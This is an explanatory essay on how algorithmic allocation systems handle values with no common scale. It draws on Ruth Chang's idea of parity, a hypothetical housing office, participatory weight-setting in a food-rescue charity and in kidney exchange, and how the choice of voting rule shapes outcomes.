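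Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, labelled the basic human values expressed in posts from 715 American users' X feeds and examined how these values related to the posts' ranking. They trace the mismatch between the feeds and users' stated values to tensions within engagement. If they are right, predicting clicks more accurately won't remove the mismatch.

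A company that wanted to rank by stated preferences would first have to collect them. It constantly observes clicks at no extra cost, but it rarely learns what users say they want, and every survey question interrupts their reading.

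## Who should decide when values have no common scale?

The table of home visits showed how many people each plan would help in town and in the country, but a manager still had to pick a plan. Some philosophers think that many pairs of values have no correct rate for trading one against the other. If that holds here, neither more thought nor better data will reveal a rate that settles the choice, and it matters a great deal who chooses and how.

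Values are *incommensurable* when they can't be measured on a common scale. The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that philosophers have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". One of these is *trumping*, where any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another (*Incommensurable Values*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following James Griffin). People still know what to choose when one value trumps another. The choice is harder when they can compare two options but can't rank them.

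### The small-improvement test

Suppose the invented housing office has one flat left and must choose between B and E. B has a 0.90 chance of keeping the tenancy and a need score of 35, while E has a 0.60 chance and a need score of 90. After a long discussion, a committee concludes that neither is the better choice, which seems to imply that they are equally good.

The test for this is to improve one option slightly. Suppose B finds a job closer to the flat, and her chance rises to 0.91. The argument then runs as follows:

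1. Neither B nor E is better than the other.
2. The improved B is better than the original B.
3. The improved B is still not better than E.
4. If the original B and E had been equally good, the improved B would be better than E.
5. So the original B and E were not equally good.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Many people would accept that step, since one percentage point hardly seems enough to settle a choice between a family in desperate need and a reliable tenant. Rabinowicz presents the same argument, which he takes from Chang, using two artists and a slightly better version of one of them.

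Chang concludes that two options can be better, worse, equal or, in a fourth relation, *on a par*. Options on a par are similar in overall value and each is better in some respects, but neither is at least as good as the other overall. The committee thinks E is on a par with both versions of B, and that the improved B is better than the original. Software that ranks people by a single score cannot represent these judgements, because if E's score equals the original B's, it must be lower than the improved B's. Rabinowicz notes that a more complex representation, such as several numbers for each option, might be able to.

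*The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test can't show whether the options are incomparable or the words used to compare them are vague. "Better applicant" may be vague, as "tall" is, so that there is no definite answer to whether the improved B is better than E. Or perhaps E is the better choice, and the committee would see this if it knew how her children would fare without a home. In *Hard Choices*, Chang rejects such ignorance as the explanation for the most typical cases.

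Under all of these accounts, the committee can't work out the right weight from the facts it has. But Chang thinks that which account is correct affects what the committee may do next. In *Human in the Loop!*, she argues that people may toss a coin when they face uncertainty, vagueness or incomparable options, but that nothing about two options on a par ever makes this permissible. She recognises outside reasons for a choice, such as saving time. Fairness between two applicants seems to be another, so her argument doesn't rule out a housing lottery.

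### A program that refers hard choices to people

Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* reports Ruth Chang's view that most AI systems wrongly assume one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. According to Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she thinks that ranking options which are on a par distorts people's values, and that acting on the distortion at scale becomes misalignment. She proposes that machines learn to recognise hard choices and hand them over to people. She doesn't want to ban machines from deciding, because she expects them to make more decisions whatever anyone says.

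In her team's recruitment example, a program applies the employer's criteria until it finds two candidates who are on a par. It then prompts the hiring committee to say which values matter most in this case. The members decide by committing to an answer, which also shapes how the program treats later candidates.

A simple version for the housing office, which is an illustration and not Chang's own model, would use a range of weights. Suppose w is the weight on keeping the tenancy, and the committee thinks any w from 0.5 to 0.7 is reasonable. With three flats to give out, C gets one at every weight in that range and D never does, so the program can settle those two cases. The other two flats go to E and F at one end of the range and to A and B at the other, so the program refers these four households to the committee.

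Setting the range of weights is itself a choice about values. If an analyst narrowed it to between 0.55 and 0.60, the flats would go to B, C and E at every weight, and the committee would never learn that there had been a hard choice. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) applies Chang's theory to the design, training and deployment of AI systems. On this approach, the office faces hard choices well before it has a list of applicants.

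Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents which optimise several objectives at once can't identify incommensurability, and that adding a human is not enough in many settings. A committee can review the list of a housing office that takes weeks to decide, but not a feed that ranks thousands of posts a second. Chang's project lasted one year and used "toy" models, so it can't show how often a real system would pause for human input, or whether busy officials would think about the question or just click through it.

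### Does every allocation imply an exchange rate?

A common reply is that officials trade values against each other whether or not they believe in a common scale. If the committee gives the flat to E, it accepts a tenancy chance 30 percentage points lower in exchange for meeting 55 more points of need. It therefore treats a percentage point of tenancy chance as worth at most 55 ÷ 30, or about 1.8, points of need.

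Now suppose that on three other occasions the committee prefers an applicant with a 0.80 chance of a lasting tenancy and a need score of 40 to one with a chance of 0.70 and a score of 70. Each time it gives up 30 points of need for 10 percentage points, so it values a percentage point at 3 points of need or more. Because its choices were inconsistent, the committee housed people with less need overall than it could have. If it had made all four choices the other way, the total need score would have been 35 points higher and the expected number of lasting tenancies the same.

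This is a good argument against judging every case from scratch and calling the values incommensurable. It shows that an observer can work out limits on the rate afterwards, and that the office does better if it sticks to one rate. It doesn't show that a correct rate existed before the committee chose. If the small-improvement test succeeds, it shows that several rates may be equally open to the committee, but that doesn't justify using a different one every month.

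The two positions are fairly compatible. The committee could choose any w from 0.5 to 0.7 without making a mistake, and should then apply it to everyone. Nobody can prove to the households that miss out that the committee chose the right number, so those households can reasonably ask who chose it and what gave them the right to do so.

### Legitimacy

Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan discuss this question in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. They use "legitimacy" to mean whether an institution is morally justified in using an automated method at all. They think the question of legitimacy should come before any comparison of how the method treats different groups.

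They distinguish two ways a decision can be arbitrary. Officials may apply their rules inconsistently, or they may consistently apply a rule that has no good reason behind it, like a coach who picks a running team by the colour of people's shoes. Software largely prevents inconsistency, but it doesn't correct a bad rule, because a program applies a badly chosen weight as consistently as a good one.

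Committees that write rules by hand don't always explain their choices better than agencies that use predictive models. Barocas and colleagues cite work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents and rarely explained why, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic aim. An agency that uses a predictive model at least has to specify its target. But it then has to combine all its aims in that target, usually as a weighted sum that few people debate.

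For decisions that seriously affect people's lives, Barocas and colleagues require an institution to explain how its target relates to goals that all stakeholders can agree on, to check that the system is accurate, and to give people a way to challenge it. They are less demanding when little is at stake, such as when a bank's software looks for card fraud.

The first requirement is harder to meet than it sounds, because all six households could agree that need and lasting tenancies both matter and still disagree about w. Shared goals narrow the dispute, but the office also needs an acceptable way to settle the rest.

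In their article on the liver score, Narayanan and colleagues argue that automation has quietly settled such disputes in favour of maximising total benefit, because benefits are easy to calculate. Many people feel that patients who are ill through no fault of their own deserve more help, but no committee would want to decide how large a penalty to impose for drinking. Narayanan and colleagues don't object to maximising total benefit, but they think an institution should adopt that goal only through a democratic process.

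### Voting on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its dispatchers decide where each donation goes, sometimes handling more than 100 donations in a day. They often chose for convenience or from memory, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the food. The charity wanted software to share donations more evenly, but its staff were unsure how to weigh need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so the neediest recipients may be a long drive away.

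*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) let the people involved in a charity's donations decide how recipients should be chosen. The 23 participants came from the charity's staff, the recipient organisations, the drivers and the donors. Each participant was shown 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose one from each pair. A program learned from these choices how much weight that person gave to factors such as travel time, poverty and the date of the last donation. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and then picked whichever model represented them better.

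For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. The program combines the rankings using a voting rule called Borda count, and a dispatcher then chooses from the top twelve. Borda count also describes how reward models pool raters' choices.

All but one participant thought the groups should have different levels of influence. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to drivers and 11 per cent to donors. Only three employees and eight people from recipient organisations took part, so each employee had about five times as many votes as each recipient representative.

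The researchers ran the finished system on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared it with what the dispatchers had done:

| | Dispatchers | Voted system |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = equal shares, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
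| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In simulations, the system sent food to poorer areas and over shorter distances than the dispatchers had, so their choices had not been on the Pareto frontier. Almost any consistent formula might have improved on an overworked dispatcher's memory. Lee and colleagues didn't test a formula written by the charity alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the voting. The charity had not yet used the system.

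Every participant said that including several groups in the voting made the process seem fairer. But one driver trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. This hardly counts against the method, since she had learned something true about how the charity works.

The way the researchers asked also changed the answers. One employee favoured poor areas when she wrote explicit rules, but when she chose between pairs of recipients, she thought about daily operations and favoured short drives. She eventually kept the model built from those choices. This fits Chang's view that people partly settle their values by choosing, although the employee may just have been inconsistent. Either way, if the researchers had used only one method, the values they recorded for her would have depended on which one they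 used.

### Public opinion on kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. If Ann's brother can give a kidney to Bob, and Bob's wife can give one to Ann, both patients get a transplant. Algorithms find these swaps in several countries. Committees set the weights that give some patients priority, often with little explanation of their choices.

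Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, took the weights from the public. They first asked 100 online workers which facts about a patient should and should not affect priority. The most common answers were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. They then asked 289 others to choose between every pair of eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or were otherwise healthy.

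The respondents penalised drinking, which Narayanan and colleagues think a committee would be reluctant to do. They preferred a light drinker with cancer in remission to a heavy drinker of the same age without cancer. Age wasn't always decisive. A healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank won 56 per cent of the comparisons, while a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission won 44 per cent.

The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. The top patient scored 1 and the next 0.24, but the researchers warn against concluding that saving the first is four times as important, since comparisons don't measure how strongly people feel.

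The algorithm avoids much of this problem by using the scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants. If several sets of swaps reach that number, it picks the set with the highest total score. In simulations of five years of matching, replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) made very little difference. To break ties, then, the public only had to supply a ranking, which is much easier to defend than an exchange rate.

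Putting the number of transplants first is still a value judgement. One extra transplant trumps, in Griffin's sense, every difference between patients. The researchers had a sensible reason for this rule, since they had never asked anyone to choose between two patients of one kind and three of another. But the researchers, not the respondents, settled the most important trade-off in the system.

The researchers also decided which facts counted. Respondents favoured letting a criminal record affect priority by nine to four, and having dependants by eighteen to five, but the researchers left out both because they kept only the three most popular categories. If they had kept every category with more support than opposition, the algorithm would have ranked former prisoners lower.

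The simulations matched about 62 per cent of patients whether or not they used the scores. When they used the scores, they matched the most preferred kind of patient nearly twice as often as the least preferred. Almost all the change was among pairs in which the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB, because these pairs are the hardest to match and ties among them are common. A history of heavy drinking could therefore prevent a patient with type O from getting a transplant but make little difference to most other patients. No respondent had asked for this, and nobody could have foreseen it from the survey answers alone.

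Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange before involving patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. They add that the right mix of people is unclear. A surgeon knows how skin cancer in remission affects survival, but her training doesn't make her a better judge of whether parents of small children should come first.

### The cost of waiting for agreement

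David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* describes how the public took part in developing the United States' algorithm for matching kidneys to patients. According to Narayanan and colleagues, public participation can uncover flaws that developers did not anticipate and make the final system more legitimate. But the process took a decade, during which a far worse system remained in use.

A delay like that can outweigh a large improvement. Suppose a new rule would save 100 more years of life annually than the old one, and ten years of consultation would raise this to 120. The delay would lose 1,000 years of life, and the better rule would take another 50 years to make up the loss. But if consultation prevents a serious mistake, or keeps the public from rejecting the system as Boston's parents rejected the school timetable, the delay may be justified.

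An institution could also introduce the better rule at once and keep consulting, but a flawed rule might then stay in place, as the liver score's five-year limit did. An expiry date for the interim rule would give officials a stronger reason to revisit it than a promise to review it.

### Who takes part, and what they can change

Even a quick, well-run consultation may give people little power. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 research papers whose authors called their approach participatory, and interviewed 12 of those authors. Most projects asked stakeholders about particular settings but did not let them make the key design decisions. The patients who objected to the liver score's limit had also been consulted in this way.

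The food project went further, because participants' models determined the ranking. But the researchers chose the final factors, keeping those that earlier interviewees had mentioned most and that had reliable data. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, which examines how school systems assign pupils, argues that collecting individual preferences can hold back social justice. A parent who ranks five schools on a form cannot say there that all five are poor and that the city should improve them.

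Those who take part may also differ from those affected. Nearly all of the food project's participants were white, and most of those who reported their education had a degree. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these people, who seldom knew where the food came from, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. These reasons are understandable, but they would exclude the poorest people from most projects of this kind. A larger sample wouldn't necessarily help, because even in a survey that represented the whole population perfectly, most of the answers about kidneys would come from people who will never need one.

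Finally, the voting rule affects who wins. Suppose the four groups in the food project, with the votes they were given, rank three recipients as follows:

| Group | Votes | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46 | X, Y, Z |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Z, Y, X |
| Drivers | 19 | Y, Z, X |
| Donors | 11 | X, Y, Z |

X is the first choice on 57 of the 100 votes, so it wins under majority rule. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, gives Y 119 points, X 114 and Z 67, so the food goes to Y. If the drivers had four fewer votes and the staff four more, X would win the Borda count by 122 to 115, although everyone's opinion of the three recipients is the same in all three cases.

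Participants could vote on the voting rule, but that vote would need a rule too, so eventually a body that already has authority has to decide. For the housing office, this is presumably the elected council. It could publish the lists for w at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, hear from people on the waiting list, and choose one in public. People who need a flat are usually a small minority of voters, so elections give them little protection unless the council has to hear them before it chooses.
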